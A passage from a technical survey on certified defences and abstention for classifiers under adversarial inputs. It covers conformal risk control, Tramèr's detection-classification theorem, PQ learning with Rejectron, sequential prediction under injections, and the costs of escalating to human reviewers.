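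RCP1, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues that adds noise to each input only once, needs a different argument because its guarantee holds on average over the noise. For a fixed threshold, whether the set has exactly one label is a yes-or-no function of the noisy photograph, so the Gaussian bound applies directly to the probability of acceptance. If the system accepts 60% of clean photographs and r/σ is 0.5, it accepts at least

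Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5) = 40%

of attacked ones. As with coverage, differences between photographs can only raise this average, and the noise must be fresh. With α = 0.05, selective risk is at most 12.4%.

### Detection at one distance, classification at half

Many researchers have tried to defend classifiers by detecting and rejecting altered inputs, assuming that detecting an attack is easier than classifying the attacked input correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are closely linked.

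Tramèr calls a classifier with a reject option robust on a photograph up to distance ε if it labels the clean photograph correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. From any such detector, he constructs an ordinary classifier, with no reject option, that is robust on the same photograph up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the received input. If it returns a label, return that label.
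2. If it rejects the input, search all points within ε/2 for one that the detector does not reject, and return that point's label.

Suppose the adversary has moved the photograph by at most ε/2. The search must succeed, because the clean photograph is within ε/2 of the received input and the detector labels it. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of the received input, and hence within ε of the clean photograph, so its label is correct. The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

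Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 becomes a detector for attacks up to ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of a point with a different label. A smoothed classifier that accepts only inputs with a large enough certified radius is a practical version of this detector, although it may also reject robust inputs.

Tramèr's classifier is not a practical defence because searching a whole ball for an accepted point is generally infeasible for a neural network. Prediction sets with exact bounds achieve the same conversion by changing the radius. Suppose a clean photograph's ordinary set contains the true label, and its set for radius r contains no other label. If someone changes the photograph by up to r, a system that uses sets for radius r may abstain but never answers wrongly. With sets for radius r/2, the system answers correctly for every change of up to r/2.

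Tramèr used his theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to handle 75% of photographs correctly against Euclidean changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45. The best existing classifier achieved 30% against changes of that size. Another detector, for handwritten digits, was reported to withstand changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

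The claims could still be true, because an impractical classifier with the implied accuracy might exist. Tramèr argues that such a classifier would be surprising, because the construction uses no extra training data and there is evidence that robustness is limited more by data than by computation. A simpler explanation for the claims is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already examined ten detectors and found that many failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

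The theorem applies to any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that it does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because the usual measure of patch size is not such a distance.

Results for certified detectors, whose robustness is proven, closely match the theory. Tramèr compares a certified classifier that is correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 photographs for changes of up to 4/255 per colour value with a certified detector that handles 37% for changes of up to 8/255. When both limits are doubled, the figures are 33% and 32%. These results suggest that the option to reject roughly doubles the size of the changes a defence can handle, without protecting more photographs. But two comparisons are limited evidence, and Tramèr points out that the theorem is less informative about certified defences, since unlimited computation could certify any classifier that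 is in fact robust.

Tramèr's analysis is consistent with the bound of α on accepted errors. Tramèr counts the rejection of a clean photograph as a failure, but abstentions never count as accepted errors, so a system that always abstains has an accepted-error rate of zero.

His definition also changes abruptly, because it counts rejecting the clean photograph as a failure but rejecting a copy with one pixel changed by the smallest possible step as a success. Stratified rejection instead lowers the penalty for abstaining gradually as the perturbation grows. Robust sets can bound how often the system abstains at each perturbation size. If the adversary moves the photograph by at most d, the set C_r(x̃) lies inside the set for radius r + d at the clean photograph. In the example above, the system answers 60% of photographs when d is zero and at least 42% when d equals r, and the defender can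 calculate the guaranteed share for any distance in between.

### Calibrating the errors directly

The one-label rule uses part of the allowed error rate, α, on misses that produce no wrong answer. If a set with three labels omits the true one, the miss counts towards α even though the system abstains. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2022, lets the defender directly calibrate how often the system gives a wrong answer.

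The defender chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each input and a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises. Raising λ must never increase any input's loss. With n calibration examples, the defender then picks the smallest λ for which

(sum of the calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new input is then at most α. A system that can abstain might answer only when its highest probability exceeds λ. Its loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. With 999 labelled examples and α = 0.05, the defender picks the smallest λ that leaves at most 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05.

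The proof again relies on exchangeability. If the defender could see all n + 1 examples and chose the smallest λ at which their average loss was at most α, the choice would treat all the examples alike, so the new one would have an expected loss of at most α. The defender cannot see the new example's loss, so they assume it is 1, the worst possible value. The λ they choose is therefore at least as high, and the loss is no larger. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set misses the true label and λ is the threshold τ.

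The same method does not work for selective risk, because selective risk is a ratio rather than an average of separate losses, and a stricter rule can increase it. In the earlier example, a stricter rule doubled it.

An attack breaks this guarantee just as it breaks coverage. One remedy is to calibrate on the worst loss within each perturbation ball, which requires a certificate for every calibration input. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi and colleagues show that a defender can instead add noise once to each input, as in RCP1, and calibrate to the stricter level

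Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

For α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this level is 2.7%. The proof covers losses that are 0 or 1.

### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues use this version of risk control to replace most of the computation in randomized smoothing. They decide whether to approve a label using a proxy certificate that requires only a single run of the network but is sometimes wrong.

Calibration uses clean photographs, which need no labels:

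1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each photograph for the required radius r.
2. Add noise once to each photograph, and record the probability that the network gives to the photograph's label, which comes from a vote over 50 other noisy copies.
3. Choose the smallest λ at which few enough photographs have a recorded probability above λ but failed the full certificate. With 500 photographs and a level of 2.7%, at most 12 may do so.

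For a new input, the system takes the vote, adds fresh noise once, and approves the label if its probability on the noisy copy exceeds λ. An attack can change the label only if the clean photograph fails the full certificate. Limiting how often this proxy check approves such photographs therefore also limits how often it approves a changed label, even though the defender never sees the clean photograph.

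The table compares the methods on ImageNet with r = 0.14, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05. In the last row, the system runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input.

| Method | Inputs approved | Runs to certify | Runs including the vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.1% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, then full certificate | 72.4% | 779 | 829 |

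Counting the vote, the proxy alone reduces computation by a factor of 39, and the combination reduces it by a factor of 2.4. The combination approves slightly more inputs than the full certificate because it includes the proxy's mistakes. The reported average of 779 runs to certify may slightly understate the combination's computation. If the proxy approves 56.1% of inputs, the average should be about 857, so the reported figure probably comes from a different set of trials.

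The guarantee limits the share of *all* inputs where an attack has changed the label and the proxy still approves it. With α = 0.05 and 56.1% of inputs approved, an attack could have changed up to 8.9% of the approved labels. In the experiment, 2.3% of all photographs passed the proxy but failed the full certificate, which is 4.1% of those approved. Some of these may not be vulnerable.

Like the full certificate, the proxy can approve a label that was already wrong before any attack. Without an attack, it did so for 7.6% of all photographs, which gives a selective risk of 13.5%. Under attack, an approved label can be wrong because it was already wrong on the clean photograph or because the attack changed it, and the guarantee limits only the changed labels to 5%. Robust prediction sets with the one-label rule limit wrong answers of both kinds to at most α, but their calibration requires true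 labels.

The proxy becomes less useful as the radius grows. At r = 0.5 it approved 29.0% of photographs, against 54.7% for the full certificate, and at r = 0.75 it approved none. The calibration level at r = 0.75 is about 0.08%, which would require at least 1,200 calibration photographs, but Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500. A variant that runs the network on 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration photograph does better. With a larger network, it approved 38.9% at r = 0.75, against 59.8% for the full certificate. It still needs only one run to certify a new input.

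They also attacked the proxy on CIFAR-10. With perturbations of up to 0.12, it approved 44.9% of photographs, and its false approvals made up 0.7% of the total, below the 5% limit. An attack on the full certificate's weak points might cause more false approvals, but if the assumptions hold, no attack within the ball can push their average rate above the limit.

The false-approval rate as a share of all inputs differs most from the rate as a share of approved inputs when approvals are rare. In a test on news articles in which the adversary could insert five tokens (words or parts of words), the proxy approved 4.5% of articles. The reported false-approval rate was 3.3% of all articles, which is within the 5% limit but amounts to almost three-quarters of the approvals.

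The same problem can affect individual classes. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs at r = 0.12, the proxy approved 47% overall, and 6% of those approvals were false, meaning that the photograph had failed the full certificate. The proxy approved 25% of deer, with 12% of those approvals false, and 66% of ships, with 4% false. A separate λ for each class would correct some of this imbalance but would need more calibration data. Many of the false approvals were also only just above the threshold. Among photographs to which the network gave a probability between 0.66 and 0.88, 10% to 11% were false approvals, compared with 0.1% in the most confident tenth. An adversary who can choose which photographs to submit will therefore prefer deer that the proxy barely approves.

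## Abstention when test inputs may be anything

Many real attacks fall outside any perturbation ball that a defender could certify. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites spammers who get explicit images past a filter by laying a large coloured rectangle over them. The paper's guarantee allows any test inputs, but it requires that the learner can abstain, that it sees the test inputs as a batch before deciding which to answer, and that the correct labels follow some rule from a known class.

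### Why a learner that must always answer fails

Suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and that the correct rule labels inputs below some cut-off negative and the rest positive. In the training data, every input up to 0.3 is negative, every input from 0.6 is positive, and none lies in between. An adversary then submits 0.45 repeatedly. Cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.5 fit the training data equally well but give opposite labels at 0.45. A learner that always gives the same label is wrong every time under one of these cut-offs, and a learner that guesses at random is wrong half the time on average. More training data will not help if none of it falls between 0.3 and 0.6.

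Like robust prediction sets, an accurate classifier is vulnerable if it makes any mistakes, because an adversary can find one photograph it mislabels and submit it repeatedly.

Abstention alone is not enough. A useful classifier must accept nearly all natural inputs, and if it fixes its acceptance rule in advance, it will probably accept some that it mislabels. An adversary could then fill a test batch with thousands of near-copies of one such input, such as a rare photograph. A learner that sees the batch before deciding which inputs to accept has a chance to notice the near-copies.

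### Few errors on Q, few abstentions on P

Goldwasser and colleagues call their framework PQ learning, after the distribution P of the training inputs and the distribution Q of the test inputs. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier and a region of inputs on which to accept. Two quantities measure its performance:

- the accepted-error rate on Q, which is the probability that the learner accepts an input from Q and labels it wrongly
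- the abstention rate on P, which is the probability that it abstains on an input from P.

Given enough data, a PQ learner must keep the sum of the two below any chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every correct rule in the class.

Abstentions are counted on P, even though the learner will be used on Q, because no fixed limit on the abstention rate on Q is possible. If every test input lies in the gap between 0.3 and 0.6, the learner ought to abstain on all of them. A limit on P still bounds the abstention rate on Q, because the two rates differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. If an adversary replaces 20% of the inputs and the learner abstains on 5% of P, it abstains on at most 25% of the test inputs.

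The accepted-error rate is again a share of all inputs, so the selective risk can be much higher if the learner abstains on most of the batch.

### Rejectron on a line

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for classifiers that fit the training data as well as its own classifier does but disagree with it on many test inputs.

1. Choose a rule h from the class that fits all the training labels.
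2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training input, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still accepted.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, abstain wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h on everything still accepted.

In the cut-off example, suppose there are 10,000 training inputs and 10,000 test inputs, ε is 5.4%, and h has its cut-off at 0.45. The adversary places 800 test inputs between 0.3 and 0.45 and 1,200 between 0.45 and 0.6. The first search finds the cut-off at 0.6, which fits the training data but disagrees with h on the upper 1,200 inputs, or 12% of the batch, so the learner abstains there. The second search finds a cut-off just above 0.3, which disagrees with h on the other 800, or 8%, and the learner abstains there too. A third search finds no disagreement, so the algorithm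 stops. Outside the gap, all fitting rules agree, and every answer is correct.

If just 300 test inputs had fallen between 0.3 and 0.45, the algorithm would have stopped after the first round and labelled them negative. All 300 labels could be wrong, but they make up only 3% of the batch.

On this line, the learner could have abstained on the whole gap without looking at the test inputs, but that approach fails for other classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that abstaining wherever rules that fit the training data disagree can mean abstaining on every test input, even when P and Q are identical. Suppose the correct rule labels some interval positive and everything else negative, and all training labels are negative. Any new input might lie in a tiny positive interval, so the fitting rules disagree about all new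 inputs. Rejectron abstains only on a stretch that contains no training inputs but more than a share ε of the test batch. An adversary creates such a stretch by submitting the same input thousands of times.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the class of rules is. The VC dimension d measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs, because no cut-off labels a smaller number positive and a larger one negative. It is 2 for intervals and m + 1 for flat boundaries in a space with m features.

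Goldwasser and colleagues' bound covers an adversary who knows h, the training data and the correct rule. Nature draws n honest test inputs from P, and the adversary replaces as many as they like with anything. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron accepts and mislabels at most a share ε of the resulting batch, and would abstain on at most a share ε of the original honest inputs, where

ε = √(2d · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n.

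For d = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives the 5.4% used above. For d = 100, it gives 53%, which is useless. Reducing that to 6.5% takes a million training inputs and a million test inputs.

The defender can also lower ε and allow more abstentions. With d = 1 and n = 10,000, limiting accepted errors to 1% raises the bound on abstentions to 29%.

In ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, the error falls roughly as d/n, so making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as much data. When P and Q may differ, the same reduction takes a hundred times as much. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, where both the training set and the batch must grow as d/ε².

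### Why the bounds hold

The error bound follows from the stopping condition. The correct rule fits all the training data, so it is always among the candidates in step 2. It disagrees with h wherever h is wrong, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted test inputs, the algorithm would not have stopped. This argument does not depend on where the test inputs came from.

The bound on abstentions has three steps.

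1. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The region where the learner abstains therefore depends on h and at most 1/ε other rules.
2. Every rule that the algorithm finds agrees with h on the training inputs, so the learner never abstains on a training input.
3. The training inputs and the honest test inputs are exchangeable. If a fixed region contains k of these 2n inputs, the probability that all k are test inputs is at most 1/2ᵏ.

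The third step concerns one fixed region, but the adversary influences which region the algorithm ends up with. A class with VC dimension d can divide 2n inputs in only about (2n)ᵈ ways, which limits the number of possible regions. Summing the probabilities over these regions gives the bound. The argument uses exchangeability, as conformal prediction does, but requires it only of the honest inputs.

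### What the guarantee takes for granted

The proof assumes that the class contains the correct rule. If the best rule in the class mislabels a share η of both the training and the test examples, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee both an accepted-error rate and an abstention rate below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this limit is 5%. The approach is therefore poorly suited to tasks on which even the best classifiers make many mistakes.

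The learner also needs a large batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a service that must answer immediately could run the check daily and flag suspicious answers afterwards, but this does not help someone who has already acted on one. The learner can reuse the acceptance region on further inputs from the same Q. But if an adversary who has seen the region changes Q, the guarantee lapses until the learner has processed a new batch.

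The guarantee requires labels to follow the same rule in training and testing, so it fails if, for example, a new law redefines which images are illegal. It still holds when an edit changes an input's true label, because the correct label is that of the input received. With robust prediction sets, such an edit can make the guarantee apply to the wrong label.

Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the search in step 2 to ordinary training. They build an artificial dataset in which every training example appears n + 1 times with the label that h gives it, and every accepted test input appears once with the opposite label. Step 2 needs a rule that makes the fewest errors on this dataset. For n = 10,000, the dataset has about 100 million entries. Finding such a rule is NP-hard for many simple classes, so no efficient method is known for the worst case.

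### A fixed price for each abstention

Kalai and Kanade replace the separate limit on abstentions with a fixed penalty for each one, smaller than the penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Their learner chooses abstentions to minimize the largest total penalty that the batch could incur under any rule that fits the training data.

In the cut-off example with a penalty of 0.1 per abstention, answering everywhere could make the upper 1,200 answers wrong, for an average loss of 0.12 per test input. The learner instead abstains on all 2,000 inputs in the gap, for an average loss of 0.02. This calculation uses only the training data and the batch, so not knowing P or Q puts the learner at no disadvantage.

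When both sets contain n inputs, the expected cost per test input is at most

price × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n.

The second term is about 0.3% for d = 1 and n = 10,000, far below Rejectron's 5.4%. It shrinks at the faster rate of ordinary learning because the learner is not required to accept nearly all of P when the test inputs come from another distribution. The first term can be larger than necessary. If no input is more than twice as common under Q as under P, a refined bound removes the first term and doubles the second.

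A similar bound holds when an adversary replaces test inputs of their choice, but it depends on the share of inputs replaced instead of the distance. If the adversary replaces 20% of the inputs and the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.023 with 95% probability. The user must be able to specify this penalty, which is easier for a content filter with paid reviewers than for a medical diagnosis.

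### Training distributions that make the search feasible

Neither method avoids the difficult search. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) recall in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that PQ learning for arbitrary training distributions is equivalent to a learning problem known to be hard even for halfspaces. Halfspaces are rules that separate the two labels with a flat boundary. Researchers believe that the running time must grow exponentially in the square root of the number of features.

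They get around this by assuming that the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. Their algorithm searches for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test batch than under the training distribution. Where that polynomial takes extreme values, nearly all test inputs must come from outside the training distribution, so the algorithm can abstain there and reject few inputs that were drawn from it. The algorithm repeats this until no such polynomial remains, then labels the remaining inputs using a polynomial fitted to the training labels.

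If some halfspace labels every example correctly, the running time for learning halfspaces with m features is m raised to a power that grows as log(1/ε). If no halfspace is perfect, the power grows as 1/ε⁴, or on the order of 10,000 for ε = 0.1. These algorithms are efficient only in the theoretical sense that the power does not depend on m. They also assume a Gaussian distribution, which photographs do not follow.

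"Tolerant" in the title refers to a related problem in which the learner may abstain on the whole batch if it detects a shift. Earlier efficient algorithms could reject a batch because of a tiny shift, while the new ones accept batches whose total variation distance from the training distribution is of order ε.

Like the 2024 work, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) fits a polynomial to the training labels, but it only needs polynomials that approximate the correct rule in average absolute difference, a weaker condition than average squared difference. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) makes no assumption about either distribution. Instead, its learner may request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the batch, which is enough for an efficient algorithm for halfspaces. This approach suits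 a defender who can pay people to label unusual but possible training inputs.

### One input at a time

Many services must answer each input as it arrives and cannot wait for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of T inputs. In each round, the adversary either lets through an honest input drawn from a fixed distribution or injects an input of its choice. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the true label. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was honest. The learner never finds out which inputs were honest.

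Without abstention, an adversary can force a mistake in every round of the cut-off example. The adversary submits an input between the largest known negative and the smallest known positive, and whatever the learner answers, some remaining cut-off makes it wrong. The number of mistakes an adversary can force this way is called the Littlestone dimension. It is infinite for cut-offs, although their VC dimension is 1.

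With abstention, and with the distribution of honest inputs known, the 2023 learner has a total error of order d² · log T. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this to order d · log T. For any β > 0 their learner satisfies

mistakes ≤ d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3),

expected abstentions on honest inputs ≤ 2T / β.

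For a million rounds, d = 1 and β = T, this allows at most 48 mistakes and, on average, at most two abstentions on honest inputs, no matter how many inputs the adversary injects.

On the line, the learner tracks 1 + βρ, where ρ is the probability that an honest input falls in the current gap. When an input arrives inside the gap, the learner calculates what this number would become under each label. If at least one label would reduce it by a quarter or more, the learner answers with the label that leaves the larger number. A mistake then reduces the number by at least a quarter. Since the number starts at 1 + β or less and never falls below 1, the learner can make at most 48 mistakes. If neither label would reduce the number that much, the learner abstains. This happens only when ρ is below 1/β, so honest inputs hardly ever fall in the gap.

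The learner therefore answers on some inputs whose labels it cannot determine, because it would learn a great deal from a mistake. This is sensible when mistakes do little harm. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program comes next, where a wrong guess wastes a little time. The approach is less attractive for medical diagnosis, which Goel and colleagues give as a motivation.

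A learner that does not know the honest distribution makes far more errors. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proved that an adversary can force mistakes and honest abstentions to total order √T even when d = 1, which is about 1,000 in a million rounds. The proof uses a tree with √T levels in which each node has √T children, and the correct rule labels a single path from root to leaf positive. The stream moves down this path, presenting random children of each node for √T rounds. A learner that answers "negative" makes about one mistake per level and learns nothing from it about the next level. If it abstains instead, it makes √T honest abstentions, because any one of the levels may be the honest distribution.

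*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) showed that both kinds of error can still grow more slowly than T for every class with finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues then showed that, for any 0 ≤ a < 1, a learner can limit mistakes to order Tᵃ and honest abstentions to order d · T¹⁻ᵃ, and that for some classes no learner can do better.

These results for an unknown distribution require the adversary to fix the injections in advance. Blanchard and colleagues handle an adversary who reacts to the learner only for certain classes of classifiers. For linear classifiers with p features, their bounds include a term of order p⁵ · log⁵ T. Even with two features and a million rounds, that term exceeds the number of rounds unless the hidden constant is small.

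These guarantees assume that the learner finds out whether its answers were right. Blanchard and colleagues show that essentially the same guarantees hold when the learner sees no label after an abstention. Many services instead get labels only for the inputs on which the system abstained.

### Noisy labels and sequences of actions

The sequential adversary chooses inputs but cannot falsify labels, which is known as a clean-label attack. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs and extends the approach to labels that are sometimes wrong at random. Without noise, a single positive label at 0.5 proves that the cut-off is at 0.5 or lower. With noise, that label may be wrong, so the learner has to decide how much evidence to collect before it narrows the gap. Heinzler's guarantees for noisy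 labels cover only cut-off rules.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from an expert's recorded demonstrations. The program has the expert's states and actions from a training environment, such as sunny roads, but only the states from a test environment, such as icy roads. It should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should do about as well as the expert until it stops.

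Running Rejectron separately at each of H steps would multiply the amount of data required by H². SeqRejectron instead works on whole runs. It compares the program's policy with a small set of other policies that fit the demonstrations, and stops at the first step where any of them would act differently. A small set is enough because of a symmetry argument. If K comparison policies and the expert's policy were all random draws from the same pool, the expert's would be the first to depart from the program's in at most one run in K + 1. The real expert is not a random draw, but a result from game theory extends the bound to every policy in the pool. For policies without randomness, the amount of data required then does not grow with H, as long as the total cost of a run stays bounded.

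The method makes the demanding assumption that someone has already observed the expert at work in the new environment, so it cannot prepare a program for conditions that no expert has faced.

### Compared with prediction sets

Conformal prediction and PQ learning make nearly opposite assumptions.

| | Ordinary prediction sets | Robust prediction sets | Rejectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Any | Any with a bound on its scores | From a class that contains the correct rule |
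| Test inputs | Exchangeable with calibration inputs | Within a ball around such inputs | Anything |
| Labels | May be random | Label of the clean input | Fixed rule, applied to the input received |
| Works on | Single inputs | Single inputs | A batch |
| Limits | Misses | Misses under attack | Accepted errors, and abstentions on honest inputs |

A poor classifier produces large conformal sets, but a false assumption about the class of rules is harder to notice. If no rule in the class fits the training data, the assumption is clearly wrong. But a rule that fits perfectly may still be wrong on the test inputs, and a large neural network can fit almost any training labels.

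PQ learning also limits abstentions on honest inputs, which a coverage guarantee alone does not do. The sequential learners differ from adaptive conformal inference in the same way. They must answer nearly all honest inputs and get nearly all their answers right, whereas adaptive conformal inference can meet its long-run guarantee by outputting only full and empty sets.

### Trials on neural networks

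The bounds are almost uninformative for modern networks. A network with a million weights typically has a VC dimension d of a million or more. With d at one million, reducing ε to 10% would take about seven billion labelled training inputs and as many test inputs. Experiments therefore use the idea without the guarantee.

Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small network on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. Their adversary found one misread image of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed. These copies made up half of the test set. In place of Rejectron, they trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and abstained on inputs that clearly looked like test inputs. With a suitable threshold, this kept both errors and abstentions on ordinary letters low. SelectiveNet, which fixes its acceptance rule in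 advance, reportedly had an error rate of 76.78% on the adversarial test set.

That figure is too high for the test set as described. Half of the inputs were adversarial and SelectiveNet accepted 76% of all inputs, so at most about 66% of those it accepted were adversarial. SelectiveNet made almost no mistakes on ordinary letters. The comparison still supports the point that an acceptance rule fixed in advance cannot react to repetition. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, reports a trial of similar scale in which a classifier learns to tell odd digits from even ones using only 0 to 5 and is then tested on all ten digits.

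Small perturbations are a harder test because the altered images look much like unaltered ones. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) tried Goldwasser and colleagues' implementation on deep networks and found that barely altered images could pass the selection and cause large errors. In theory, a perfect search over a class containing the correct rule would have caught them, but a network trained by gradient descent does not do that search. An adversary can also attack the second classifier directly. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) describes an attack that changes an image to both flip its predicted label and make it pass for training data.

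Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, consider overfitting the most serious obstacle to using Rejectron in practice. A flexible network can memorise a batch of inputs and disagree with the original classifier h on almost any of them, adversarial or not. They train one group of networks to disagree with h on the new inputs and another to disagree with h on fresh inputs from the training distribution, while both groups keep agreeing with h on the training data. If disagreement is much easier to achieve on the new inputs, their distribution has probably shifted in a harmful way.

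They also replace the n + 1 copies of each training example with a single weight, which removes the need for the enormous dataset, and they adapt the training objective to more than two labels. On images and tables, their test detected shifts better than existing methods, especially with few test inputs, sometimes as few as ten. The test applies to the batch as a whole, so a user learns that the classifier may no longer be reliable but not which answers to discard.

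## Escalating uncertain inputs to a person or a stronger model

When a classifier abstains, the input still needs a decision, so escalation passes it to a reviewer, either a person or a stronger model. The reviewer can be wrong, and an adversary can trigger more escalations than the reviewer can handle.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose the system escalates a share e of all inputs and reviewers have time for a share c. The total error rate is then

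a + h · min(e, c) + u · max(e − c, 0),

where a is the accepted-error rate, h is the reviewers' error rate on the inputs they review, and u is the error rate on escalated inputs that nobody had time to review.

Robust prediction sets bound a even under attack, but they do not bound h or u. Better reviewers cannot reduce a, because they never see the inputs that the system accepts. For example, an escalation rule by Wang and colleagues intercepted 81.9% of the cases in which a group of models agreed on a wrong answer. However, the peer-pressure attack by Hu and Su got some wrong answers past the rule in single-answer sets.

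### When an attack fills the queue

Consider a system that receives 10,000 inputs a day and escalates 3% of them when not under attack. Reviewers then receive 300 inputs a day and can handle 500. If the accepted-error rate is 1% and reviewers mislabel 10% of the inputs they review, the system makes 100 + 30 = 130 errors a day.

An adversary now alters 500 of the inputs and forces 90% of them into review, for instance with a set-size attack such as OPSA. The altered inputs produce 450 reviews and the other 9,500 produce 285, for a total of 735, which is 235 more than the reviewers can handle. Altering an input adds 0.87 reviews on average, so altering 230 inputs, or 2.3% of the day's traffic, uses up the spare capacity.

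The damage depends on what the system does with the inputs that reviewers don't get to. If reviewers pick their 500 inputs at random, the remaining 235 will include about 91 unaltered inputs and 144 altered ones.

- **Refuse.** The system makes no extra labelling errors, but 91 unaltered inputs get no answer. That is about a third of the unaltered inputs that needed review.
- **Delay.** The backlog grows by 235 inputs a day. After ten days it holds 2,350 inputs, nearly five days of work. When the attack stops, reviewers have only 200 free places a day, so they need about 12 more days to catch up.
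- **Answer anyway.** Suppose the classifier's top label is wrong on 40% of the unaltered inputs in the excess and on 80% of the altered ones. The excess then adds about 152 errors. With 100 accepted errors and 50 by reviewers, the day's total is about 302, up from 130.

Answering anyway also weakens the guarantee. If robust prediction sets limited accepted errors to 1% of inputs, the 235 extra answers raise that limit to 3.35%. An adversary who wants one particular input mislabelled can fill the queue first and then submit that input. If reviewers work in order of arrival, they won't review it. Random selection would give the input a 68% chance of review, but the system would have to hold back its answers until it had made the selection.

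Refusing to answer is safer when a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. Delay works only for inputs that can wait, which rules out most fraud checks and content filters. If neither is acceptable, the operator needs enough review capacity for the worst attack, which can be calculated from the limit that robust prediction sets place on how many abstentions an adversary can force. For example, if 10,000 inputs arrive each day and at least 95% keep a single label under every permitted perturbation, at most about 500 need review, even if the adversary alters all of them. This limit does not apply to an adversary who can submit extra inputs of any kind.

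The same arithmetic applies when the system escalates inputs to a slow computation. For example, an attack that makes a proxy certificate reject inputs forces the system to run the full smoothing certificate on each of them.

### People who decide with prediction sets

The system can show reviewers the prediction set along with the input. Two large experiments measured how people make decisions using such sets, but neither included adversarial inputs.

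*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 600 people, 450 of them in the main experiment. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identifying emotions in Reddit comments, or classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. One group had no help, another saw the classifier's three most probable labels, and a third saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of help, told participants what it was, and let them choose labels outside the set.

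On all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three labels, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, average accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The conformal sets did not consistently make people faster, so an operator cannot count on them to increase capacity. The table describes the classifiers and shows how often participants with conformal sets chose an answer from the set.

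| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Coverage | Average set size | Answers chosen from the set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 95% |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 92% |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 99% |

On emotions and names, the classifier alone was more accurate than people who had its help. Escalation can still reduce errors on such tasks, but only if people are more accurate than the classifier on the escalated inputs.

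People tend to struggle with the same inputs as classifiers. In the trial, participants' accuracy fell as the sets grew, even among those who never saw the sets. Estimating h from reviewers' accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore gives too low a value. Single-label sets helped people most, but a system that accepts those sets never sends their inputs to a reviewer, so the benefit in an escalation system is probably smaller than in the trial.

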